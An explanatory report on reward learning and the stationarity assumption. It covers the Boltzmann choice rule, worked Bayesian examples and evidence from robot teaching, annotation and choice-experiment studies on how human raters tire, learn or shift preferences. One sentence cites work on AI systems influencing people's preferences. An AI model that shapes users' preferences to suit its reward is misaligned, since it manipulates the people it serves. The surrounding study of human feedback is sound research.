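# How participants learn, tire and change their preferences while a machine elicits a reward function

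## What does a reward learner assume about the person who answers?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person wants from that person's choices, ratings or demonstrations. Engineers use it for goals that are too hard to specify in code, such as courteous driving or a tidy kitchen, which involve trade-offs that people recognise on sight but struggle to put into a formula. The algorithm, called a reward learner, produces a reward function, which scores behaviours by how much the person wants them. A robot or a language model then trains on those scores. For language models, the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

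To infer a reward function from someone's answers, the learner needs a model of the person that gives the probability of each possible answer for each thing the person might want. Most models in use assume that the person never changes, an assumption called stationarity. This person knows what they want before the first question, understands the task, and answers the hundredth question as carefully as the first. Giles and Chan (2020) set out to relax stationarity in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, and reported that the vast majority of work on learning from imperfect demonstrators makes this assumption.

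### One question about two motions

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup across a kitchen table. It shows its owner two motions and asks which is better. Motion A keeps the arm low, and motion B swings it high. A question like this is a query, and a run of queries in one sitting is a session. The owner could also give a demonstration by taking the controls and steering the arm herself.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used almost this set-up with a Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Participants steered the arm towards a goal from a keyboard and then answered 15 questions about pairs of motions. The simulated version of the task describes a motion by three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The reward of a motion is a weighted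 sum of such features, so the robot only has to learn the weights.

The standard link between weights and answers is the Boltzmann choice rule. For a pair of options it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

φ(A) is the list of feature values of motion A, and θ is the list of preference weights, one for each feature. The dot product θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)) multiplies each difference in feature values by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the amount by which the person values A above B. The choice consistency, β, sets how reliably the person's answer reflects this difference. At β = 0, they answer at random, regardless of their preferences. As β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the motion they value more approaches 1. In between, they make mistakes more often when the two motions are closer in value.

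The formula has a long history outside robotics, where psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard rule, economists the logit model and statisticians the Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the Boltzmann model the most widely used model of human feedback and give one way to derive it. They assume that the person perceives the value of each option with a random disturbance and picks whichever looks higher. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

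The same model applies to demonstrations, but with more options. The learner assumes the owner chose her trajectory from all those the arm could have made, each with a probability proportional to exp(β θ·φ). Steering an arm is harder than picking the better of two clips, so β can be lower for demonstrations. In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set it at 0.02 for demonstrations, compared with an implicit 1 for comparisons.

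### How the answers add up

In an example with one feature, how low the arm stays, motion A scores 1 higher than motion B. The robot starts with a 50% probability on each of two hypotheses: that the owner likes a low arm (θ = 1) and that the owner dislikes it (θ = −1). It assumes β = 2.

The owner picks A. Someone who likes a low arm would do so with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, and someone who dislikes it would do so with probability 12%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the two results to sum to one. This raises the belief that she likes a low arm from 50% to 88%. If she picks A again, the learner repeats the update, and the belief rises to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%.

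Each A multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and each B divides them by the same amount, so the result depends only on how many of each the owner picks, not on their order. If she picks A five times and then B five times, the robot ends at 50%, just as it would if she had alternated. A person reading those ten answers would suspect that something happened in the middle, but the calculation cannot account for that possibility.

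Conditional independence permits the multiplication. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume that a response depends only on the current query and the reward weights, and that a person giving a demonstration does not consider earlier ones. Systems that replace the weighted sum with a neural network keep this assumption. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write the standard training objective as a sum with one term for each recorded preference, so the order of the preferences does not affect it either.

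Many learners use active learning, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Order then affects which questions come up, but still not how much each answer counts. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists assumptions that such methods commonly make, the first being that preferences are stable over time and do not depend on the sequence of queries.

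The framework of Bıyık and colleagues can account for the length of a session in one place. Their robot can subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and they suggest that the penalty could reflect how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot stops asking when no remaining question's value exceeds its penalty. But this treats tedium only as a burden on the person, because the model assigns her answers the same likelihood however bored she is.

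### A tired owner

Now suppose the owner has been answering for an hour and her real β has fallen to 0.5. She still likes a low arm, but on the same pair of motions she now picks A only 62% of the time. The robot still interprets each answer as if she were right 88% of the time.

| Answers in a row for A | Robot's belief, assuming β = 2 | Belief the answers justify at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
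| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |

The robot is 98% sure of her preference after two agreeing answers, but at her real level of care it would need eight to justify that confidence. Its overconfidence matters most when she makes mistakes. She will pick the wrong motion twice in a row about 14% of the time, and the robot will then be 98% sure of the opposite of what she wants. Under the robot's model, the chance of two wrong picks in a row is about 1.4%.

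Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved general versions of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The higher the β that a learner assumes, the more confident it becomes from the same data. After a mistaken answer, the likelihood it gives to the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β does less harm. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains a best fit to the answers at any assumed β, and a β that is too low mainly keeps the learner uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone without a good estimate of β to guess low.

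They also found that earlier work had mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value. They propose measuring it instead. The person first answers questions about a reward function that the experimenter supplies, so the right answers are known, and the learner fits β to the person's answers. In simulated grid worlds, this clearly beat the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. However, the procedure estimates β only once, at the start of the session, and the learner uses that value for the rest of the session.

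### What can move

A small change to the notation shows where a real person could depart from the model. Let t count the queries:

P(A over B at query t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βₜ θₜ·(φₜ(A) − φₜ(B))))

Stationarity is the claim that one can erase every t on the right-hand side. Three quantities carry one.

The weights θₜ can change over time. The owner may come to care more about spilled coffee after the robot ruins a tablecloth, which is preference drift. Or she may never have thought about arm height and form a view only as she watches the clips, which is preference discovery. With drift, her early answers were accurate when she gave them, but with discovery, she gave them before she had much of a preference to report.

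The participant's consistency βₜ can also change. Fatigue lowers it, but practice with the interface may raise it, so it need not fall steadily from the first query to the last. Because β and θ enter the formula only as a product, the answers alone cannot show whether β fell or every weight in θ shrank by the same factor.

The term φₜ represents her beliefs about the task, or the features as she understands them. She may at first mistake a low pass over the table for a near-collision, then see by the tenth clip that the arm has plenty of room. This is task learning, in which her answers change even though her preferences haven't. Demonstrations are especially susceptible to it because the demonstrator has to know how the arm responds to the keys.

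Giles and Chan give examples of both kinds of change. Beliefs change when a demonstrator learns more about how a robot moves, or when a few examples correct a labeller's misreading of the instructions. A listener who has to try a genre of music to tell how much they enjoy it is discovering a preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also gives θ a time index, but uses θ to represent a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. That suits the paper's subject, which is how an AI system may influence people's preferences. It is too broad for working out why an answer changed between query 5 and query 50, because boredom and a misread instruction need different remedies.

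### Simulated participants

Most tests of reward learners would not reveal any of these changes, because a program answers the queries in place of a person. Researchers use programs because the answers are immediate and free, and because they can repeat a run as often as the statistics require. Bıyık and colleagues repeated one set of simulations 100 times. Most importantly, the experimenter has chosen the simulated participant's weights and so knows the right answer. Bıyık and colleagues measured success by how closely the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones, which nobody can compute for a person. In the matching studies with people (15 for two computer simulations and 12 for the physical arm), they relied on participants' ratings instead. They also had these participants rank the features before the first query to encourage consistency, so the protocol itself produced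 some of the stability that the model assumes.

The best-known attempt to make simulated participants more lifelike is *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) observed that earlier studies had used a perfect teacher, which always prefers the clip with more true reward, and they added five flawed teachers.

| Teacher | Departure from the perfect teacher |
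|---|---|
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Flips its answer with probability 0.1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip (discount of 0.9 per step) |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the two clips equal when their rewards are close |

The two learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly with Stoc and Mistake. None of the settings that produce wrong answers depends on how many queries the teacher has already answered. Mistake gets one query in ten wrong throughout the session. Stoc errs more on close pairs, so its share of wrong answers can rise or fall as the robot's behaviour improves and the clips change, but the rule behind the answers stays the same. Myopic involves time, but only within a single clip of a few seconds.

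The practice is much the same five years later. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref flaws to a setting where people rate one clip at a time, and again flips labels with a fixed probability. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops with a single set of weights and a Boltzmann likelihood. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a Boltzmann teacher and one that flips 10% or 15% of its labels. It explains that the second is the harder test because it corrupts easy comparisons as readily as close ones, producing labels that no reward function can fit.

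Researchers who have added variety to the simulated respondents have mostly not made them vary over time. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates a crowd in which each member gets a random β between 0.1 and 10 and a random rate of accidental slips of up to 20%. These ranges produce error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that Brown and colleagues observed in people in 2019. The parameters differ between members but stay fixed for each one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes errors depend on what the clips contain, such as how similar they are, and leaves it to future user studies to measure how often real non-experts err in these ways.

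Some studies do simulate people who change. The simulated demonstrators of Giles and Chan learn as they go. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose weights change once, at a set query, which is a crude model of how people change. In some simulations, the person went from weighing every feature to using only the most important one. In others, the person switched to an entirely new set of weights. After a switch to new weights with five features, the better of their two active-learning methods overtook randomly chosen questions again within 20 comparisons. With ten features, neither method did better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes they did worse, because they were still relying on answers that reflected the old weights.

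Some studies now report results from human labels alongside those from a scripted teacher. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for seven datasets, using new labels from four participants for the robot-arm tasks and labels from an earlier study for the walking and hopping tasks. The average scores were close, at 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. These scores measure fully trained robots and pool every label a person gave, so a participant who improved steadily and one who gave up halfway could produce the same score.

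## What changes have been seen in people who train robots and reward models?

Researchers can see how a participant changes only if they record the same person at least twice, and few studies of people who train robots or reward models have done so. The clearest record comes from people who sort documents for a machine-learning system, a job much like answering queries. That record is more about what they were looking for than how carefully they looked.

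### Labellers who redraw the category

Someone who trains a spam filter marks each email as spam or not. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, pointed out that the labeller's idea of spam can change as she works, and called this change *concept evolution*. A labeller might begin by marking every newsletter as spam, then meet one that she signed up for and decide that subscriptions don't count. Her early labels now contradict her later ones, even though she labelled carefully throughout.

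In the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. Although the experts presumably knew that inconsistent labels damage a classifier, they gave only 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, on average, which means each changed about 37 labels.

Some of those changes must have been slips, so Amershi reported a test of symmetry. With two labels, the test compares the number of pages that moved from yes to no with the number that moved from no to yes. If the rule behind a person's answers stays the same, slips included, the two numbers should be about equal, because the order of the sessions wouldn't matter. For someone who changed 37 labels, a split of at least 25 to 12 would be significant. The difference was significant for six of the nine experts, which means their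 answers were not stationary over four weeks.

A significant result does not show why the labels changed. A labeller who only became careless can also change more labels in one direction than the other. Suppose 50 of the 200 pages belong in the category, and she gets every page right in the first session but 10% wrong in the second. She will wrongly move 15 pages in and only 5 out, which is enough for a significant result.

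As a remedy, the researchers let people sort pages into their own groups within each category, tag the groups, and move, merge or split them later. People with these tools revised their labels more often, labelled more consistently and preferred the tools to plain yes-or-no labelling. This suggests that people's criteria were changing and that they needed help remembering earlier decisions. It is harder to see why extra sorting would help someone who is bored.

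In the notation of the previous section, concept evolution is mainly a change in φₜ, the features as the person understands them. Changes in φₜ and θₜ are harder to separate for preferences than for spam. A labeller who refines "spam" is trying to capture a category that other people share, but only the robot's owner can define what "the better motion" means to her. When she revises what counts as better, she may be reading the clips more accurately, working out what she wants, or both. The same difficulty arises with people who grade language model outputs. Shankar and colleagues reported in 2024 that these graders revise their criteria as they go, and called it criteria drift.

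### Ten weeks of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of carefulness over time. Three undergraduates labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between 14 March and 24 May, while the software recorded the time of every label.

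Agreement between the three annotators fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. κ measures agreement corrected for chance. With five labels, those values mean any two annotators chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The steepest fall was between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). κ for the whole dataset was 0.76, which still counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, and Abdulmumin and colleagues note that comparable projects typically publish only this overall figure. They also cite an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá in which agreement declined across batches, but whose researchers did not investigate the cause.

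The researchers think part of the explanation is that annotators began labeling on autopilot. They counted how many times in a row each annotator gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two annotators and weaker for the third. For the same two, runs of five or more labels also became more common from the fifth batch on, which is when agreement dropped.

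That looks like fatigue, but the length of a run also depends on how often a person uses each label. If labels come in random order, the average run is:

mean run length = 1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the share of tweets that get label i. The published dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 without any autopilot. An annotator who reads every tweet carefully but has become stricter about what counts as negative might therefore label 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive. Her average run would be nearly 1.8, and she would disagree more with colleagues who had kept the old standard. Concept evolution could therefore produce both symptoms. The published run lengths are raw averages, not adjusted for each annotator's mix of labels.

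The kind of disagreement ought to help distinguish a moving boundary from carelessness, because a moving boundary would produce more disputes between two neighbouring labels, whereas carelessness should spread errors more widely. Most disputes were between negative and neutral, with 1,448 pairwise disagreements against 420 for the next most common pair. However, Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the trend in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They report in their results that confusion between negative and neutral grows in the later batches, but in their discussion that it stays stable while confusion rises across all pairs of labels. Their charts show raw counts, so some of the growth reflects the larger number of tweets in the later period, about 2,000 against 1,565 in the earlier one.

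The factor that they consider most important is how far apart in time the three annotators labelled the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last label on a tweet | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label at the same moment share a similar level of energy and a similar reading of borderline cases. But the time between annotators' labels also grew over the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, so the table partly reflects the decline in agreement across batches. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute of each other are also working at the same pace, perhaps in the same room. The software hid each annotator's labels from the others but could not stop them from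 talking. If they did, conversation produced some of the early agreement, and agreement later fell partly because they were no longer talking as they labeled.

The annotators' speed gives little support to the fatigue explanation. Their median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, which looks more like practice than haste. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Difficulty didn't explain much either, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length. Outside pressure may matter more, since the fifth batch coincided with the end of an academic quarter, when there are more tests and deadlines.

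These annotators changed in some way, but the evidence does not establish that βₜ fell. Agreement with other people can fall even if every individual stays perfectly consistent. Sentiment has no correct answers to check the labels against, and each annotator saw a tweet only once, so there were no repeated queries to show whether they had become less consistent with themselves.

### Teachers under a stream of questions

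*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reports that a stream of questions led some participants in an earlier robot experiment to "turn their brain off". Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) described that experiment in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*.

In one study, 24 people taught four concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and hands. Each concept was an arrangement of two coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, had a pink triangle on top and a square at the bottom. The teacher set out two shapes and either told Simon whether they formed a house or tested the robot by asking it. In one session Simon never asked for an example, and in another it asked for a new one after every label. In a third it asked only under certain conditions, and in a fourth only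 when the teacher invited a question.

Some teachers felt bombarded when Simon asked after every label, and several felt they had become peripheral. One found this session "really easy because I didn't have to think". Yet the concepts Simon learned were no less accurate than in the other two sessions with questions, and teachers answered a larger share of its requests, although the researchers had expected people to comply more when the robot made fewer requests.

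A teacher can therefore disengage without becoming careless. Someone who no longer keeps track of what the robot knows can still see that a pink triangle sits on a square. When the questions are that easy, a drop in engagement need not lower βₜ. The result applies less well to a choice between two similar arm motions, where the person has to weigh one feature against another.

The experiment also varied when the robot asked questions, but included no comparison between early and late questions. Everyone taught the session without questions first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in later sessions. Each kind of session also used a different concept, and people found some concepts more intuitive than others. The remark about switching off is good evidence that constant questions can bore people, but it does not show how many questions it takes to bore them or how many wrong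 answers result.

Bignold and colleagues measured accuracy directly, because their task had known right answers. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning watched a program learn to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed. Ten students gave evaluative advice, approving or disapproving of the program's last action. The other ten gave informative advice, telling it to accelerate left or right. At each step, both groups had half a second to press a key, or they could do nothing. They stopped when they thought the program had learned or when they tired of helping.

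The students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps and were about twice as accurate. They also advised on nearly twice the proportion of available steps, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Its p-value was 0.11, which counts as significant only because Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons.

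Bignold and colleagues suggest that even the large gap in accuracy comes from reaction time, so it may have little to do with care. If a student presses "left" a moment late, left is probably still the right direction, but if she presses "wrong" a moment late, the program may already have switched to the right action, and her criticism is applied to that instead. Consistent with this, informative advice was least accurate near the bottom of the valley, where the best direction changes. A learner that estimated β from these answers would treat late responses as noisy judgment.

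The study includes one comparison over time, based on self-report. Although the researchers explained the problem and its best solution to everyone before the session, both groups rated their understanding higher afterwards than before. The informative group started lower, but the gap between the groups had closed by the end. This suggests task learning, a change in φₜ, within a single short session, but the ratings don't show whether the students' advice also became more accurate.

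When participants can stop, fatigue is also harder to see in their answers, because tired people leave early instead of giving worse answers. The answers they do give look steadier than those of people who had to continue.

### A hypothesis about strained raters

Working conditions may push a rater's answers in a particular direction, which would have more worrying effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who work under prolonged distress may come to favour responses that validate feelings immediately and delay advice. In the report's notation, this would be a shift in θₜ, at least while the strain lasts.

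Strain among raters could shift the average preference in the labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance that they pick the validating response by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ. For example, if raters would otherwise split evenly between two responses, and strain shifts 20% of the labels by 15 percentage points, the validating response wins 53% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this three-point shift. By contrast, fatigue that only lowers β pulls choices towards 50% without making the less valued option the favourite.

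A preference of 53% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12 under the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1. A language model trained on that reward can magnify the preference. Training balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model. In the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the validating response by about 3.3.

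All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who spend their days reviewing violent and abusive material. They predict that the more distressing content a rater has seen, the more the rater will prefer validating responses. This prediction is testable, but the test requires records that companies hold privately.

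The paper proposes a way for outsiders to audit finished models. Its pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open language model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The paper acknowledges that this could show differences in emotional style between models, but not that strained raters caused them. It therefore suggests a mechanism to look for but reports no observations of people changing.

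### Scores without a clock

The robot researchers could have reported more about how participants changed, using the answers they already had. Cakmak and colleagues logged the time and position of every event, but compared their results by type of session. Bignold and colleagues broke accuracy down by the car's position and speed, and reported the rest by group. More recent work on preference learning often evaluates only the finished product, as the 2026 study of video-based optimal transport did. None of these results shows whether people answered the last query as well as the first. These studies are too few to show how common the omission is across the field, but fixing it would take little effort. Economists who run choice experiments routinely know the order of their questions and can compare early answers with late ones.

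Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets for language models often include timestamps but may lack reliable identifiers for raters, and usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Even with precise timestamps, an analyst cannot reconstruct a session without knowing which answers came from the same person.

The findings about text annotators may not apply to robot studies, even though better records are lacking, because the scale is very different. At nine seconds per tweet, one batch of 500 took about 75 minutes, and the Setswana annotators' agreement did not begin its clear decline until they had labelled two batches. The participants who trained the Fetch robot in the study by Bıyık and colleagues answered 15 questions. If tiredness from comparing robot motions set in as slowly as those annotators' agreement declined, the session would end long before anyone noticed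 it.

That comparison probably understates what can happen in 15 questions. Watching two clips takes more effort than reading a tweet, and the teachers who felt bombarded by Simon were teaching only one concept. Learning is also likely to matter more in short sessions. The annotators had guidelines with six worked examples for each category, and they discussed their disagreements over the practice tweets before the main task. The students who advised the car had a five-minute introduction, so they did the rest of their learning while the computer was recording their answers.

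People who compare language-model responses for a living are more like the Setswana annotators, because they may do similar work for weeks. They could realistically become less careful over time or gradually change their standards. In a robot study that lasts a few minutes, there is at least as much reason to doubt the first answers as the last.

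## What do choice experiments show about early and late answers?

For decades, economists have used surveys called discrete choice experiments, in which each respondent makes a series of choices. Each time, the respondent picks one of a few options described by the same short list of attributes. Analysts use the answers to value things that have no market price, such as a clean river or a shorter drive to work.

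In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) analysed a survey about five rare kinds of fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the Irish border. The 624 respondents each answered 16 questions, which offered two conservation schemes and the option of doing nothing. Each scheme would save at least one of the five kinds of fish and cost the respondent a one-off tax rise. Doing nothing was free, but all five would die out.

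The analyst fits the Boltzmann choice rule, as a reward learner does, with the number of species saved and the tax as the features. Economists call β the scale, and many write λ for it and β for the weights. The respondents' willingness to pay to save one species is the weight on a species divided by the weight on money, which was about €25 in the simplest model. β cancels out of that ratio, so if everyone becomes noisier by the same factor, the estimate becomes less precise but doesn't shift.

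A robot learns the weights of one owner, whereas an economist usually estimates those of a population. The economist can therefore test for changes by position in the sequence by comparing 624 first answers with 624 sixteenth answers.

### How economists test for a change

The usual test gives each question t its own scale, αₜ, but keeps the weights β the same throughout. The analyst replaces β with αₜβ and sets α₁ to 1. A falling αₜ suggests fatigue or boredom, and a rising one suggests learning.

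Extra parameters always improve the fit a little, so the analyst has to check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed answers, and values closer to zero are better. If nothing changes over T questions, twice the improvement in log-likelihood follows a χ² distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

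In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) applied this test to several transport surveys. In one, 1,110 people in Atlanta each answered eight questions about toll lanes. The log-likelihood was −5,715.62 with a single β and −5,703.53 with a separate β for each question. Twice the difference is 24.2, and if β were constant, a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. β was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first. Someone who picked the better of two options 75% of the time at the first question would do so 79% of the time at the eighth.

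A more flexible test fits a separate model to each question, so that the weights can also differ. With p weights, this adds (T − 1)p parameters. The test can detect a respondent who first looks mainly at the toll and later gives more weight to travel time, a shift that no change in β can reproduce. Rolfe, Bennett and Louviere, in *What information do the error terms hide in Choice Modelling*, similarly distinguish between learning that may change respondents' criteria, and so the weights, and learning that may let them apply the same criteria with less noise.

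Either test can mislead if everyone answers the questions in the same order. If the first question is easy, the first answers will look careful. Hess and colleagues used only surveys that shuffled the questions for each respondent, and they doubted that most earlier studies of fatigue had done so.

### Thirty years of conflicting results

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from *Use of the logit scaling approach* (Bradley and Daly, 1994). Respondents compared up to 16 pairs of options, 13 on average, and the scale fell significantly as the survey went on. Researchers have cited this result ever since as a reason to keep surveys short. In 2010, reviewers of a forecast for Californian high-speed rail even suggested that models are unreliable unless they allow for error that grows during the survey.

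Other studies disagree with it and with one another. According to the review by Hess and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues (2002) found a lower scale in the second half of 12 questions, but Adamowicz and colleagues (1998) found no change over eight questions, and Hole (2004) found none over nine. Holmes and Boyle (2005) asked only four questions and found that answers to the last were the most consistent. Bateman and colleagues (2008) asked 16 and found that answers to the last were the most reliable and those in the middle the least.

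Several researchers found that consistency rises and then falls, but their estimates of when it peaks differ widely. It peaked after six questions in a study by Hu and after nine in one by Caussade and colleagues. Rolfe and colleagues cite work by Brazell and Louviere in which consistency appeared to improve over the first 36 questions and decline after about 50, although the differences were not statistically significant. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, respondents from two online panels answered as many as 30 questions. The increase in satisficing, the use of shortcuts to save effort, was detectable but limited.

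Hess and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 1994 study, re-examined the question using five surveys from four countries, with nine separate samples and about 7,200 respondents in total. The table gives the scale at the last question for eight of the samples, estimated with the simpler of their two kinds of model.

| Sample | Respondents | Questions each | β at the last question (first = 1) | Significant at 5%? |
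|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | No |

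The ninth sample, 304 commuters in another Australian city, also showed no sign of fatigue over 16 questions. Only the Danish non-commuters ended with a lower β than they started with. Their β dropped to 0.35 at the second question and then partly recovered, which doesn't look like tiredness.

Hess and colleagues traced the drop to the first question, where these respondents tended so strongly to choose the option on the left that travel time had no detectable effect on their answers. This habit made the first answers easy to predict, so β was high for that question in the model with a scale for each question, even though those answers revealed the least about what these respondents wanted. The habit weakened quickly from the second question on.

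Allowing β to vary barely changed the estimated prices, as expected, since β cancels out of them. In the first Atlanta sample, the value of an hour's travel time fell from $11.45 to $11.44.

The evidence that weights change is harder to interpret. Hess and colleagues report that separate models for each question fitted significantly better in every sample except the first from Atlanta, even after allowing for changes in β. But in the surveys with 15 or 16 questions, they counted the extra parameters as if there were only eight questions. For the Sydney commuters, they used 34 degrees of freedom, but their formula gives 90. With the correct degrees of freedom, the improvement remains significant in the rail survey (p ≈ 0.01) and is borderline for the Sydney non-commuters (p ≈ 0.06). It is not significant for the Sydney commuters (p ≈ 0.72) or the other Australian city (p ≈ 0.36).

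Where the weights did change, they did not all change in the same direction. Rail passengers became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, by different amounts. The third Atlanta sample became more sensitive to tolls and travel time. In Denmark, the largest change was a weakening preference for the left-hand option.

### Why the 1994 survey may have been unusual

Bradley and Daly drew nine options for each respondent and presented random pairs of them until they could infer the respondent's full ranking. Hess and colleagues suggest that seeing the same options repeatedly may have bored people, which would make the fatigue real but specific to that design.

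The stopping rule could also have lowered the estimated scale without any fatigue. Nine options make 36 pairs, but participants answered only 13 questions on average, so the researchers must have inferred the order of most pairs. If a traveller prefers a fast train to a bus and the bus to a slow train, the researchers don't need to ask her about the two trains. They can't infer the order of two options that are next to each other in her ranking, so more of the remaining questions will be close calls for her as the survey goes on.

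The Boltzmann rule accounts for close calls only if the analyst has the participant's weights right. Suppose the analyst fits one set of weights to everyone, and one participant cares about comfort more than most. A pair that is nearly tied for her may look like an easy choice under the average weights. If she picks the option those weights rank lower, the analyst will attribute her choice to noise. Such pairs are more common late in the survey, so β appears to fall.

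### Differences between people can look like change

That example depends on a model that ignores how people differ. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) consider such differences an important reason for the conflicting findings. Using a survey about the management of Polish forests, they showed that the size of the apparent position effects depends on whether the model allows for unobserved differences in people's weights and scale. In an earlier version of the paper (2012), they noted that this matters especially when the analysis uses too few questions per person.

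In the Atlanta surveys, Hess and colleagues' results depended on whether their model let travellers differ in how much they cared about time and tolls. With one set of weights for everybody, they found significant changes in scale in the second and third samples but not in the first. When they let the weights vary between travellers, only the first sample showed a significant change.

Respondents may also change in different ways. If half of them tire while the other half get better at the task, the average β might not change. Campbell and colleagues designed a probabilistic decision process model to find such groups. They divided the 16 questions about fish into an early phase (questions 1 to 8), a middle phase (9 to 12) and a late phase (13 to 16). They then defined seven classes of respondent by whether the weights or the scale in the early and late phases differ from those in the middle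 phase.

The model doesn't assign anyone to a class outright. The probability of a person's 16 answers is an average over the classes:

P(answers) = Σ_q π_q P(answers | class q)

π_q is the share of respondents in class q, and the analyst estimates the shares together with the weights and scales. Once the model is fitted, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each class.

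| Pattern over the 16 questions | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Weights and β both stable | 65.9% |
| Weights differ in the early phase | 4.5% |
| Weights differ in the late phase | 1.0% |
| Weights differ in both | 11.1% |
| β differs in the early phase | 7.5% |
| β differs in the late phase | 0.7% |
| β differs in both | 9.4% |

About two-thirds of the respondents were stable, even though few of them had probably thought much about Lough Melvin's fish before. But in the standard test, which assumes one pattern for everybody, β was about 12% lower in the late phase than in the middle, which looks like mild fatigue across the whole sample. The model with classes fits the same answers much better, with a log-likelihood of −6,993 against −7,372.

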